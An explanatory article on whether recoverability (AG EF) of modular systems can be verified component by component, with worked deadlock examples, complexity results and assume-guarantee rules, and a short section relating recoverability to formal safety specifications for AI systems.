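# Checking component by component whether a modular system can always recover

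## What it means for a system of parts to be recoverable

Recoverability is a property of systems that move from state to state, such as machines, programs, communication protocols, and mathematical models of these. A system is recoverable if, from every state it can reach, it can get back to a state that its designers count as acceptable. For example, a lift is not recoverable if some combination of faults leaves it in a state from which no reset, repair or sequence of button presses can return it to normal service, even if that combination occurs only once in ten years.

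Computer scientists and control engineers know how to test whether a single small system can always recover. Most real systems, though, consist of parts that different people build and check separately, and recoverability is a property of the whole system. It is harder to determine how far checking the parts one at a time can establish that property, and the answer depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

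### States, steps and goals

A model of a basement drainage pump has four states: Ready, Running, Jammed and Flooded. A state describes the system at one moment, in as much detail as the model keeps. A transition is a possible step from one state to another. The pump starts in Ready. It can go from Ready to Running, and from Running to either Ready or Jammed. When the pump is in Jammed, someone can try to clear the jam, which takes the pump to Ready if it works and leaves it in Jammed if it fails. No transition leads to Flooded.

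A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the starting state. Ready, Running and Jammed are reachable. Flooded is in the model, but the pump can never enter it. A goal state is one that the modeller counts as recovered, here Ready. The pump may leave a goal state after reaching it, and normally does.

Logicians write recoverability as AG EF goal. The notation comes from computation tree logic (CTL), which treats the possible futures of a system as a branching tree. Read from the left:

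- A: along every path the system might take from its starting state,
- G: at every point on that path,
- E: there is at least one path onward
- F: on which, now or later, the system is in
- goal: a goal state.

The pump satisfies the formula because Ready is a goal state, and Running and Jammed each have a step to it. A reachable state with no path to a goal state is called a stuck state, and a single stuck state makes the whole system unrecoverable. A stuck system may have halted, or it may move forever among states that have no path to a goal state.

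The property goes by several names. In control theory, the goal states are called "marked" and a recoverable system is called "nonblocking". *An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification Using Special Events* (Pilbrow and Malik, 2016) describes nonblocking as the usual way to express the absence of both deadlock (the system halts) and livelock (it keeps moving and never finishes). *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), a thesis on generating systems automatically from specifications, calls the property "resettability" when the goal is a reset state. None of these versions sets a time limit, but *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) requires that whenever the system reaches a bad state, some path leads to a safe state within k steps. With Jammed as the bad state and Ready as the safe one, the pump meets this requirement for k = 1.

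### Recovery that is possible and recovery that is certain

Recoverability is closely related to safety and inevitable recovery. Safety here means that the system never reaches a bad state (AG not Flooded). Inevitable recovery means that every continuation leads back to the goal (AG AF goal), whereas recoverability requires only that some continuation does (AG EF goal). Small changes to the pump can give it some of these three properties without the others.

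| Version of the pump | Never Flooded (safety) | Can always get back to Ready (recoverable) | Always does get back to Ready (inevitable recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | yes | yes | no |
| Attempts to clear a jam always fail | yes | no | no |
| Attempts to clear a jam always work | yes | yes | yes |
| As described, but a jam can cause a flood, and someone can then drain the basement and reset the pump | no | yes | no |

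The original pump's recovery is not inevitable, because there is one path on which its attempts fail forever. The second version is safe, but it never works again once it jams. The fourth floods and is still recoverable, so recoverability is no substitute for safety. The only implication among the three properties is that a system that will return to its goal can return to it. Accordingly, *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) treats the guarantee of returning infinitely often as a stronger form of nonblocking.

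People often settle for the weaker property because the stronger one fails for reasons that don't matter to them. In *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, Valmari (2015) gives the example of Peterson's algorithm, which lets several processes take turns at a piece of code that only one may execute at a time. A waiting process checks repeatedly whether its turn has come. The model includes a path on which it checks forever, so inevitable access fails although the algorithm is sound. The standard repair is a fairness assumption, roughly that a step which stays available is eventually taken. Valmari finds these assumptions awkward for modellers and for his tools. Checking only the weaker property, EF, makes them unnecessary, though he admits that it may or may not be strict enough in practice.

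For the pump, a fairness assumption would be that if people keep trying, they will eventually clear the jam. That may be true of a jam, but it is a poor assumption for a program that retries the same failing action. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) calls for explicit limits on attempts and execution because recovery can itself repeat or stall.

Unlike recoverability, safety and inevitable recovery can be tested one run at a time, by checking each possible history of the system for a flood, or for a point after which Ready never comes. Formulas in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), the language of many verification tools, are also evaluated on each run separately, so LTL cannot express "always possibly". The first two pumps in the table show why. Every run of the pump that nobody can unjam is also a run of the original pump, one in which no attempt succeeds.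 Any LTL formula true of all the original's runs is therefore true of all the broken pump's runs, so no such formula can hold for the first pump and fail for the second. When *Reactive Synthesis* appeared, both tracks of the main competition for synthesis tools used LTL or variants of it, so entrants could not be given recoverability as a specification.

In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) gave a method for proving such properties in a linear-time setting by writing a separate formula for each system. He also asked what use it is to know that something might happen, and answered that a possibility proof is a sanity check on the model, since a model in which the user can never press a key is wrong. Recoverability seems somewhat more useful than that when an operator or controller can choose the next step, because they can use a path back if there is one, and no choice of theirs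 will help if there isn't.

### Putting parts together

A component is a part with its own states and events and a boundary where it meets other parts. The composition of several components is the system they form when they run together. In Pilbrow and Malik's definition, an event that appears in two components is shared, which means it happens only when both are in a state that allows it, and both move at once. If an event appears in only one component, it is private, and only that component moves. A state of the composition is a list of the components' states, and it counts as a goal state only if every component is in a goal state.

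Suppose only a technician can clear a jam in the pump. The technician is a second component with two states, On site and Away, both acceptable. Leaving and returning are private events. Clearing the jam is a shared event, which requires the pump to be Jammed and the technician to be On site. The composition has 4 × 2 = 8 joint states, but only six are reachable because the pump still never floods. The composition is recoverable, since from (Jammed, Away) the technician can return and clear the jam, which makes the pump Ready.

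That path exists whether or not the technician intends to come back, because the E in the formula lets every component do whatever would help. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) illustrate this in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* with a memory protocol for a multiprocessor computer. Its specification used an AG EF formula to state that each processor could always eventually read and write, but the formula requires only that all the processors acting together could bring that about. They call this "collaborative possibility". If some components may work against the goal, the problem becomes a game, and the question is whether the cooperating components have a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the others do.

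Assuming that components cooperate can hide real faults. Valmari first modelled Peterson's algorithm with processes that always come back for another turn, and he found with a checking tool that a waiting process could always still get in. When he gave each process the option of stopping for good, he found a state, with just two processes, in which one had stopped and the other waited forever. His model used the number 0 both for "not trying to enter" and for "waiting at the first gate", so a process that had stopped looked like one ahead in the queue. The error didn't show in the first model because sooner or later another process arrived at the same gate and incidentally released the one waiting there.

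### Why check the parts separately

Checking AG EF is easy given the full composition. A program lists the reachable joint states and looks for any with no path to a goal state, and Pilbrow and Malik note that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of transitions. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of components. If each component has k states, two have up to k × k joint states, since each state of the first can occur with each state of the second, and n components have up to k to the power n. Shared events usually make some combinations unreachable, but rarely enough of them to prevent this growth.

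Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*, illustrates this "state explosion" with numbers. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states of each process gives over ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes instead gives 100 quintillion. A checker that visited a million states a second would take under three hours for the first system, about four months for the second, and some three million years for the third. Tripakis calls state explosion the number one problem in formal verification and says it is still unsolved, though much less crippling than it was forty years earlier.

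Checking twenty components of ten states each separately means examining 200 states. If separate checks were enough to determine whether the whole system can recover, the work would grow linearly with the number of parts instead of exponentially. A supplier could also replace one part without anyone having to re-examine the rest. But Alur and colleagues observe that a component may satisfy an EF formula, which holds when a given kind of state can be reached, while a system that contains the component does not. So a separate check has to include some information about the component's surroundings, and engineers have two standard ways to do this.

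An interface is a description of a component that others may rely on without seeing the component's internals. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines it simply as a set of ports and flows through which the component communicates. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) warn in *Contracts for System Design* that interfaces often give other developers too little information to build on safely.

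A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component when that assumption holds. Rules for combining contracts then yield guarantees about larger assemblies. Benveniste and colleagues say the main use of contracts is to make hidden assumptions explicit. They list missing information about interference through shared resources among the omissions that cause failures between manufacturers and suppliers.

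### Recoverability as a specification for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers hope to give AI systems the kind of guarantees that engineers seek for aircraft controllers. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a guarantee that others can audit, such as a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The guarantee may not hold in practice if the world model is inaccurate.

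Recoverability is a natural candidate for the second part. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements on correct behaviour, and one of the specification languages they suggest is a probabilistic relative of CTL, so the framework can include properties of the AG EF type. It arguably also needs such a property, because they want the AI system monitored as it runs and disabled if the world model turns out to be wrong. Since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, they ask for a backup system that can bring the whole system to a safe state. No backup can do this from a stuck state, so someone would have to prove in advance that the main controller stays in recoverable states, meaning states from which a way back exists.

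*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues more generally that designers cannot realistically aim for AI systems that behave correctly in every situation in open-ended environments, and that they should ask which actions are materially irreversible and whether people can still interrupt and reverse what the system does. Even if this is right, recoverability could only be one specification among several, because a system can pass through terrible states and still satisfy AG EF.

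The division into parts matters even at a small scale. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility, gives the example of an agent that edits a private file. A saved copy may make the edit recoverable, but restoring it can erase work a colleague has done in the meantime. A world model has far more parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building large world models from simpler modules to keep the computation manageable, and splitting the proof about the whole system into smaller proofs about its components. Proving recoverability this way requires a method for inferring what holds for the whole system from what holds for each component.

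## Two recoverable robots that get stuck over shared tools

A system may be unable to recover even if every component can recover on its own, so the simplest method, checking each component separately, is not enough. Counterexamples include systems small enough to write out in full.

### Six states, one of them stuck

Two robots work at a bench that has one tool A and one tool B, and every job needs both. Robot 1 picks up A, then picks up B, finishes its job, and puts both down. Robot 2 does the same but starts with B. Each robot has three states (idle, holding one tool, holding both), and its goal state is idle. A robot alone at the bench cycles through these three states, so it is recoverable.

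Together the robots have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states. Three of these would put the same tool in two grippers, which leaves six reachable states.

| Robot 1 holds | Robot 2 holds | Possible next steps | Can both get back to idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | robot 1 takes A, or robot 2 takes B | yes (goal state) |
| A | nothing | robot 1 takes B, or robot 2 takes B | yes |
| A and B | nothing | robot 1 releases both | yes |
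| nothing | B | robot 2 takes A, or robot 1 takes A | yes |
| nothing | A and B | robot 2 releases both | yes |
| A | B | none | no |

The robots can get stuck in only two steps. Robot 1 picks up A, and robot 2 picks up B. Each then waits for the other's tool, and neither will release its own until it finishes a job it cannot start.

The tools are components too, with the states Free and Taken, and picking one up is an event that the robot and the tool share. Each robot is still recoverable when checked separately with both tools included.

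Checking components in pairs isn't enough in general either. Suppose robot 1 takes tool A then B, robot 2 takes B then C, and robot 3 takes C then A. Any two of these robots can always get back to idle, because if both hold their first tool, the second tool that one of them needs is still free. All three get stuck when each holds its first tool. More generally, in a ring of n robots built this way, any n − 1 can always recover, but all n together can get stuck.

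### Two repairs

One fix is to make both robots take A before B. The robot holding A then keeps the other from starting, so the bench has five reachable states: both idle, robot 1 holding A, robot 1 holding both, robot 2 holding A, and robot 2 holding both. None is stuck, because whichever robot holds A can always finish.

The rule works for any number of robots and tools, provided that each robot takes its tools in the order of one common list and releases them when its job is done. The robot holding the tool furthest down the list, of all those in use, can only need tools that are further down still. Those are all free, so it can finish and release everything. The same argument then applies to the remaining robots, until every tool has been released. An engineer can check the robots one at a time and needs to know only the order in which each takes its tools. The drawback is that robot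 2 may have to hold A through a long stretch of work that needs only B.

The other repair is to let a robot that holds one tool put it back. The six states remain, but the system can now leave the stuck one. Robot 1 puts A back, and robot 2 takes it, finishes and releases both tools. Only one of the robots needs this move. This repair guarantees less than the common order does. Robot 1 can pick up A and put it back forever while robot 2 holds B, so the return to idle is possible but not inevitable. With the common order, both robots are idle after every third step, whatever they do. Putting a tool back also works only if a robot can safely let go of it halfway through a job.

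### Goals that never coincide

Components can also fail to recover without ever waiting for each other. Suppose two machines alternate between Working and Open, and an inspector needs both to be Open at once. Each tick of a clock is a shared event that switches both machines. Machine 1 starts Open and machine 2 starts Working. Each machine on its own is Open at every other tick, but together they alternate between (Open, Working) and (Working, Open) forever. No other state is reachable, so the machines can never both be Open. A rule about the order of taking tools would not help, since the machines share only the clock. Letting one machine stay Open for an extra tick would solve the problem.

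A shared supply can cause a similar failure. Two vehicles are at their base, and each may make one trip to a remote depot. Driving back takes 3 units of fuel from the depot's tank, which holds 5 and gets no deliveries. The goal is to have both vehicles at the base. If only one vehicle exists, it can always return, but if both go out, only one can.

The system is stuck before either vehicle runs short. When both vehicles are at the depot and the tank still holds 5 units, either vehicle can get home, but not both. In temporal logic notation, "EF vehicle 1 home" and "EF vehicle 2 home" are true, while "EF both home" is false. For the machines on the clock, too, what each can reach differs from what they can reach together.

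Taking turns helps the robots because they return the tools. It doesn't help the vehicles, because the first one home leaves only 2 units of fuel in the tank, which strands the other if it then sets out. A reserve rule would prevent this by letting a vehicle leave the base only if the tank holds 3 units for it and 3 for every vehicle already out. With 5 units, one vehicle never makes its trip, but neither is stranded. To apply this rule, a dispatcher has to know the most fuel each vehicle might need. Continuous resources such as electrical power can run out in the same way.

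### A trap that does no harm

Checking components separately can also reject a usable one. Suppose a drill has a command that switches it into reverse at full speed. This strips the gears, and the drill can't return to normal afterwards, so on its own it isn't recoverable. In the workshop, though, the command is an event shared with the drill's controller, which never permits it. The drill therefore never reaches the stripped state, and the drill and controller together are recoverable.

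The controller has to prevent the move because it could not undo the damage. Composition can remove a component's moves but never add any, so if the drill cannot return from a state on its own, it cannot do so in any system. As Pilbrow and Malik note, one component in such a state is enough to block the entire system. The trap is harmless only with this controller. If a supplier replaces it with one that permits every command, the system will no longer be recoverable, even though the new controller may well be recoverable on its own.

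So recoverable parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for a recoverable system. The robots, machines and vehicles each pass the check individually but form systems that fail it, while the drill fails the check but belongs to a recoverable system.

### How hard the question is in general

*Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) examines how hard it is to decide, from full descriptions of the components, whether their composition can recover. The difficulty comes from shared events. Masopust describes it as well known that separate checks suffice when the components share no events, since each can then return to its goal and stay there while the others do the same.

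Computer scientists measure difficulty with classes of problems:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

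P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most experts believe all three differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, state that deciding whether a set of components is nonblocking (the control theory term for recoverable) is PSPACE-complete. In Masopust's version, every component is already known to be recoverable on its own, but the problem is no easier in the worst case.

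Masopust's proof resembles the story of the drill. He starts from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether some sequence of shared events can bring several components to their goal states at once. He adds a new shared event x, which each component allows only in its old goal states. In one chosen component, x leads to a state that is not a goal and whose only exit is a second x. In all the others, x leads to a goal state with no exit. Every other state now counts as a goal, so each component is recoverable on its own. If the components can never all be in their old goal states at once, x never happens and the whole system is recoverable. If they can, x may happen once, and the chosen component is then stuck because none of the others allows a second x. Deciding whether the whole system can always recover therefore also solves the original problem.

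Masopust shows that the problem is NP-hard even when the components share only one event. He considers this case because engineers sometimes model timed systems as components that share only the tick of a clock. The proof uses machines like the two that alternate between Working and Open, but with longer cycles, and the number of ticks so far represents an answer to a logic puzzle.

A puzzle with two unknowns, x and y, shows the idea. An odd number of ticks means x is true, and an even number means x is false. If the number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, y is true, and if it leaves remainder 0, y is false. Remainder 2 has no meaning, so one machine with a cycle of three ticks is away from its goal at those times. A second machine, with a cycle of six ticks, represents the condition "x or y". It is away from its goal only when x and y are both false, at ticks 0, 6, 12 and so on. Both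 machines are at their goals at ticks 1, 3 and 4 of every six-tick cycle, which correspond to the three ways to satisfy "x or y". Adding machines for the conditions "not x" and "not y" leaves the puzzle with no solution, so the machines are never all at their goals at the same tick.

Masopust uses another prime number for each additional unknown to encode satisfiability. This is the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Because the pattern repeats, the system is recoverable exactly when all the conditions can be met. The machines stay small, but with ten unknowns the pattern takes up to 6,469,693,230 ticks to repeat.

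Pilbrow and Malik call the general problem NP-complete, which conflicts with these results. They cite Gohari and Wonham (2000), who found in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* that a polynomial-time algorithm for designing controllers for systems of many components is very unlikely to exist. Rohloff and Lafortune describe that work as a proof of NP-hardness, a result they strengthen. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. If a PSPACE-complete problem were in NP, then NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few experts expect, so PSPACE-complete is the right label. Pilbrow and Malik's algorithm doesn't depend on this mistake.

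The distinction matters to anyone who wants guarantees that others can audit. If the problem were in NP, every recoverable system would have a reasonably short proof of recoverability that a computer could check quickly. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some recoverable systems have no such proof.

Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Gohari and Wonham concluded that in general one must construct a state space of exponential size, but a problem in PSPACE needs only polynomial memory, which Rohloff and Lafortune find somewhat encouraging. A checker can keep a few joint states at a time and recompute the others when needed, instead of storing them all. It will probably still need exponential time in the worst case.

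### What remains possible

Unless P equals PSPACE, no method can always be both correct and fast for arbitrary components. This includes methods that summarise each component in an interface and then combine the interfaces, because if both stages were always correct and fast, the whole method would be too. Any method must therefore be slow on some systems, leave some undecided, or accept only components that follow certain rules.

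Laštovičková and Masopust prove in *Verifying Nonblockingness and Deadlock-Freeness in Isomorphic Module Systems* that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when every component is a copy of one template. Their template contains several different components as branches, and each copy enters a branch with a private first move, so the copies can behave like a set of different components.

When the components are identical copies of one template, checking a limited number of copies shows whether any larger number can get stuck. Checking a single copy isn't always enough. Suppose committee members privately settle on yes or no, cannot change their minds, and can move to the next item only by announcing a unanimous result. A committee of two can get stuck, though a committee of one never does. If some number of copies can get stuck, so can any larger number. Laštovičková and Masopust use Rohloff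 and Lafortune's earlier result that the smallest such number, if there is one, is at most the number of states in the template. An engineer who wants to run thousands of copies of a ten-state component therefore needs to check only ten. The time needed to find the smallest number of copies that can get stuck still grows exponentially with the size of the template, roughly as n × 2ⁿ for n states.

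Limiting the number of components also helps in theory. Masopust notes, as do Rohloff and Lafortune, that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of components. But the exponent grows with that number, so this is useful in practice only when there are few components.

These results concern the worst inputs, and real systems may be much easier to check. Masopust mentions a checker that handled several practical systems of 100 million states on standard computers. Pilbrow and Malik checked systems of up to 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) states in seconds by simplifying components before combining them.

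Requiring all robots to take tools in the same order avoids the difficulty by restricting which components are allowed. An engineer can check this requirement one robot at a time, with almost no computation and for any number of robots. But it also rules out some benches that work, such as the one where the robots take their tools in opposite orders and one of them can put a tool back.

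## Assume-guarantee contracts and why safety rules do not carry over to recovery

When all robots take their tools in a common order, an engineer can check one robot while assuming the others follow that order. Contracts extend this idea to components in general by pairing an assumption with a guarantee. They need a proof rule that determines when the components' guarantees together imply a guarantee about the whole system. Such a rule exists for safety, and its proof takes only a few lines. The rule doesn't work for recovery, partly because most contracts describe single runs of a system and partly because two components can each wait for the other to act first.

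### The rule for safety

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives the rule for Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of states, an update function u that takes the current state and an input and returns the next state, and a view function v that takes the current state and returns an output. An input can therefore affect the output only from the next step on.

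To certify a machine, an engineer chooses a condition φ that picks out the safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs. Two implications must then hold for every state s and input i:

- If s satisfies φ and i satisfies α, then the next state u(s, i) satisfies φ.
- If s satisfies φ, then the output v(s) satisfies γ.

A water tank sends up to 2 litres a minute into a pipe. If it holds more than 10 litres, the excess spills into the pipe as well. A level of at most 10 litres is safe. The assumption is that at most 2 litres a minute flow in, and the guarantee is that at most 2 litres a minute flow out. A tank at a safe level has at most 8 litres left after sending water out, so another 2 litres can't take it past 10. It also has no excess to spill, so the guarantee holds. An unsafe tank can break the guarantee, since at 13 litres it sends out 5.

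Now suppose two such tanks form a loop, each draining into the other, and a tap can add water to tank 1. Capucci and Myers place two conditions on the wiring. First, the components' guarantees and an assumption about the outside world must together imply every component's assumption. Second, the components' guarantees must imply whatever the whole system guarantees to the outside. Here the outside assumption is that the tap stays closed. Tank 1 then receives only what tank 2 sends, which is at most 2 litres a minute if tank 2 meets its guarantee. Tank 2 depends on tank 1 in the same way.

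Each tank is safe only if the other one is, but induction on time shows that this circular dependence is harmless when two components both start in safe states and the outside assumption holds at every step.

1. At time 0, both states are safe.
2. If both states are safe at time t, the second implication shows that both outputs at time t satisfy their guarantees.
3. By the first wiring condition, both inputs at time t then satisfy their assumptions.
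4. By the first implication, both states are safe at time t + 1.

So both components are safe at all times. The circular argument works because tank 1's safety at t + 1 depends on tank 2's safety at t, not at t + 1. Capucci and Myers prove the rule for any number of components, and for machines whose updates are random or nondeterministic. An engineer checks two implications per component and the two conditions on the wiring, without listing the joint states.

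This approach also works for much larger systems. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, find an inductive invariant for each component under its contract. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Together, the component invariants form an invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang used this method to semi-automatically find an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB, a protocol they say no existing automatic technique could handle.

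Their running example is a toy version of two-phase commit, a protocol in which a transaction manager tells several database servers whether to commit a change or abort it. The safety property is that no two servers disagree. A transaction manager that never sent a message would satisfy this property, but every server that had reported itself ready would wait forever.

Composition never adds moves, so a component that never does something bad on its own never does it in a larger system either. This is enough for safety, which only requires certain moves to be absent. The method in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994) relies on the same idea. It requires a system to be "smaller" than each of its components, in an ordering chosen so that a smaller system satisfies everything a larger one does. Recoverability doesn't fit such an ordering, because it requires certain moves to be present.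 The pump that nobody can unjam is smaller than the original pump, but only the original is recoverable.

### Machines with the same runs

In the most basic definition, a property is a set of traces, where a trace is a record of one run. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) explains that a component is then also a set of traces, and that it satisfies the property if all its traces belong to the property's set. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, instead treat a component as a set of states, meaning assignments of values to variables. The component implements a contract if each of its states either violates the assumption or meets the guarantee. They verified this theory with the proof assistant Coq. Under either definition, a component that satisfies a contract still satisfies it after some of its behaviour is deleted.

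One might hope to fix this by having each component disclose exactly which runs are possible, so that a missing one would show. That isn't enough either. Consider a job server with two states:

- In Idle, the event "start" leads to Busy.
- In Busy, the event "poll" leaves the server in Busy, and "done" returns it to Idle.

A second server has the same states and steps, except that "start" may instead lead to a third state, Lost. The only possible event in Lost is "poll", which leaves the server in Lost. Idle is the goal state of both servers.

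The first server is recoverable and the second is not, but seen from outside, they have the same finite and infinite runs. A run that enters Lost consists of "start" followed by polls forever, and the first server can also produce this run by staying in Busy. The difference is visible in the internal state, but contracts usually describe only events at the boundary.

Van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, works out which aspects of a component's behaviour matter for each kind of property. One component can replace another in any system without breaking any safety property exactly when it adds no new finite sequence of visible events. Liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, also depend on the infinite sequences, the points at which a component may run forever without any visible event, and its "failures".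 A failure is a finite sequence together with a set of events that the component may then refuse. Failures do distinguish the two servers, since only the second can refuse "done" right after "start".

Even this information doesn't settle recoverability. Suppose both servers also have a state Paused, which allows only "poll". A "start" may lead to Busy or Paused, and so may every "poll" in either of those states. The first server can now refuse "done" after "start" and after every "poll", just as the second can in Lost. The two servers have the same runs and the same failures, and neither can run forever without visible events. But the first can always get from Paused to Busy and finish, while the second may be stuck in Lost. For recovery, a component's description has to include whether "done" can still become possible after the component has refused it.

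### Specifying sets of components

Incer and colleagues developed hypercontracts for properties that no set of runs can express. In their example, a system has a secret input, a public input and an output, and the output must not depend on the secret when a user without privileges is logged in. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs with the same public input and different outputs, so the specification has to be a set of components, which they call a compset. A component satisfies the specification if it belongs to the set.

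A hypercontract pairs a compset of permitted environments with a compset of acceptable complete systems. A component implements the hypercontract if combining it with any permitted environment gives an acceptable system. This is the right requirement for recovery if the acceptable systems are the recoverable ones. For example, the robot that takes tool B first does not meet the requirement if the permitted environments include a bench with a robot that takes tool A first.

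Whether this helps depends on what counts as a component, which the theory leaves open. If a component is a set of visible runs, the two job servers are the same component, so no compset can contain one without the other. The theory also allows components to be automata with internal states, in which case a compset can include the first server but not the second.

An engineer can state the requirement with hypercontracts, but still needs a finite description to compute with. Incer and colleagues provide one, called conic hypercontracts, for compsets that are downward-closed. A compset is downward-closed if, for each component in it, it also contains every component whose moves that component can match. The original pump can match every move of the pump that nobody can unjam, so the set of recoverable systems is not downward-closed and conic hypercontracts don't cover it.

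### Circular guarantees

The second difficulty arises even if everyone can see the components' internal states. *Open Systems in TLA* illustrates it with two processes, one controlling a variable c and the other a variable d. Both variables start at 0.

In the first version, one process guarantees that c stays 0 if d does, and the other guarantees that d stays 0 if c does. Both variables must then stay 0, because the first process to change its variable would break its guarantee before anything had violated its assumption. In the second version, one process guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and the other guarantees the reverse. If both processes do nothing, both contracts hold because neither assumption is ever met. Neither variable becomes 1, which is the kind of failure the paper calls "sins of omission".

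Two robots can get stuck in the same way if each will release its tool once the other has released its own. Both can hold on to their tools forever without breaking their contracts.

Induction on time can't prove that a robot will eventually release its tool, because there is no first moment at which it has failed to. A robot that hasn't released its tool by time t may still do so later. Induction can only prove that no violation has occurred by time t, for every t, which is enough for safety because every safety violation happens at some particular time.

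Even for safety, Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* requires the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption does. They point out that the simpler contract, "if the assumption holds, then so does the guarantee", allows a system to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. One process could set c to 1 at step 5 and the other could set d to 1 at step 7, and both contracts would still hold. The Moore machine has the required one-step delay built in. *Composing Specifications* states a general principle for inferring a system's guarantee from those of its components, and it too acknowledges that the reasoning is circular, since the assumptions and guarantees are each used to justify the other.

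The remedy for guarantees about eventual release is to order them so that each relies only on earlier ones. This is possible when every robot takes tool A before tool B. A robot that holds both tools needs nothing more from the others, so it can guarantee to release B without relying on any guarantee about A. A robot that holds A and waits for B can rely on that guarantee, so it can guarantee to release A.

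According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark gave a proof rule for non-circular sets of liveness guarantees, and McMillan later gave a rule for circular reasoning. Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) compares the usual non-circular rule to a pipeline. The proof treats one component as feeding the other, even if they exchange messages in both directions.

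McMillan's rule, from *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), handles guarantees that depend on each other by ordering them in time. To prove that P and Q always hold, it is enough to show that if Q holds up to time t − 1, then P holds up to time t, and vice versa. P can be a statement about the future, such as "any request made now eventually gets an answer". The induction then runs over the times at which requests are made, so it doesn't matter how long the answers take.

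*The circular compositional proof*, a page from a tutorial for the verification tool SMV, shows how this works for a processor that executes instructions out of order. Each instruction waits for its operands, which are results of other instructions, so operands eventually arrive only if results do, and vice versa. But the instruction that produces a result must be issued before the instruction that waits for it, so every chain of dependence leads back to earlier instructions and has to end. To prove that operands needed at time t eventually arrive, it is therefore enough to assume that the results of instructions present up to time t − 1 eventually arrive.

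The two robots have no such order. Once each holds one tool, they wait for each other. At least one of them depends on a request that is no older than its own, so the proof correctly fails.

Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used the theorem prover PVS to confirm that the rule is sound, meaning it cannot be used to prove anything false. A sound rule can still be too weak to prove some true statements. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, an earlier version of Namjoshi and Trefler's work, gave quite simple examples of true statements about two components, typically liveness properties, that several established rules cannot prove. Failing to find a proof with these rules therefore doesn't show that a system can get stuck.

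These liveness rules also prove that recovery is inevitable, which is stronger than recoverability. For the original pump, no sound rule can prove this without assuming that some attempt to clear a jam succeeds.

### A derivation: distances that add up

A rule for recoverability itself follows from the definitions. It assigns each state of each component a non-negative whole number. The natural choice is the component's distance to its goal, which is the number of steps it would need if it were alone. The sum for a joint state is the total of its components' numbers.

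**Rule (derived).** The composition is recoverable if every reachable non-goal joint state has at least one possible step to a joint state with a lower sum.

To prove it, we start from any reachable state and keep taking steps that lower the sum until the system is in a goal state. The sum falls by at least 1 each time and can't go below 0, so this must end. It can only end in a goal state, because every other reachable state has a step that lowers the sum. Recovery therefore takes at most as many steps as the sum at the start.

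Other steps may raise the sum, and the system may keep taking them forever. The rule only requires that a lowering step exists, so it proves that recovery is possible, not that it will happen. The numbers play a role similar to Lyapunov functions for physical systems, which Capucci and Myers treat with the same kind of contracts.

For a robot at the bench, the distance is 0 when it is idle, 2 when it holds one tool and 1 when it holds both. In four of the five joint states that aren't goals, one robot is idle and the other robot's next step lowers the sum of the distances by 1. In the fifth, each robot holds one tool. The sum is 4 and no step is possible, so the rule correctly does not certify the bench.

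It does certify both repairs. With the common order, one robot is always idle and the other can always take its next step, so the sum falls from 2 to 1 to 0. If robot 1 can put its tool back, returning it in the formerly stuck state lowers the sum from 4 to 2, and robot 2 can then finish.

The rule also detects the problem with the two vehicles that share a fuel tank, but one step late. When both are at the depot with 5 units in the tank, each has distance 1, and either can lower the sum by driving home. That leaves 2 units, which is too little for the other vehicle to leave, so no step lowers the sum. The condition fails in this second state, although recovery was already impossible in the first.

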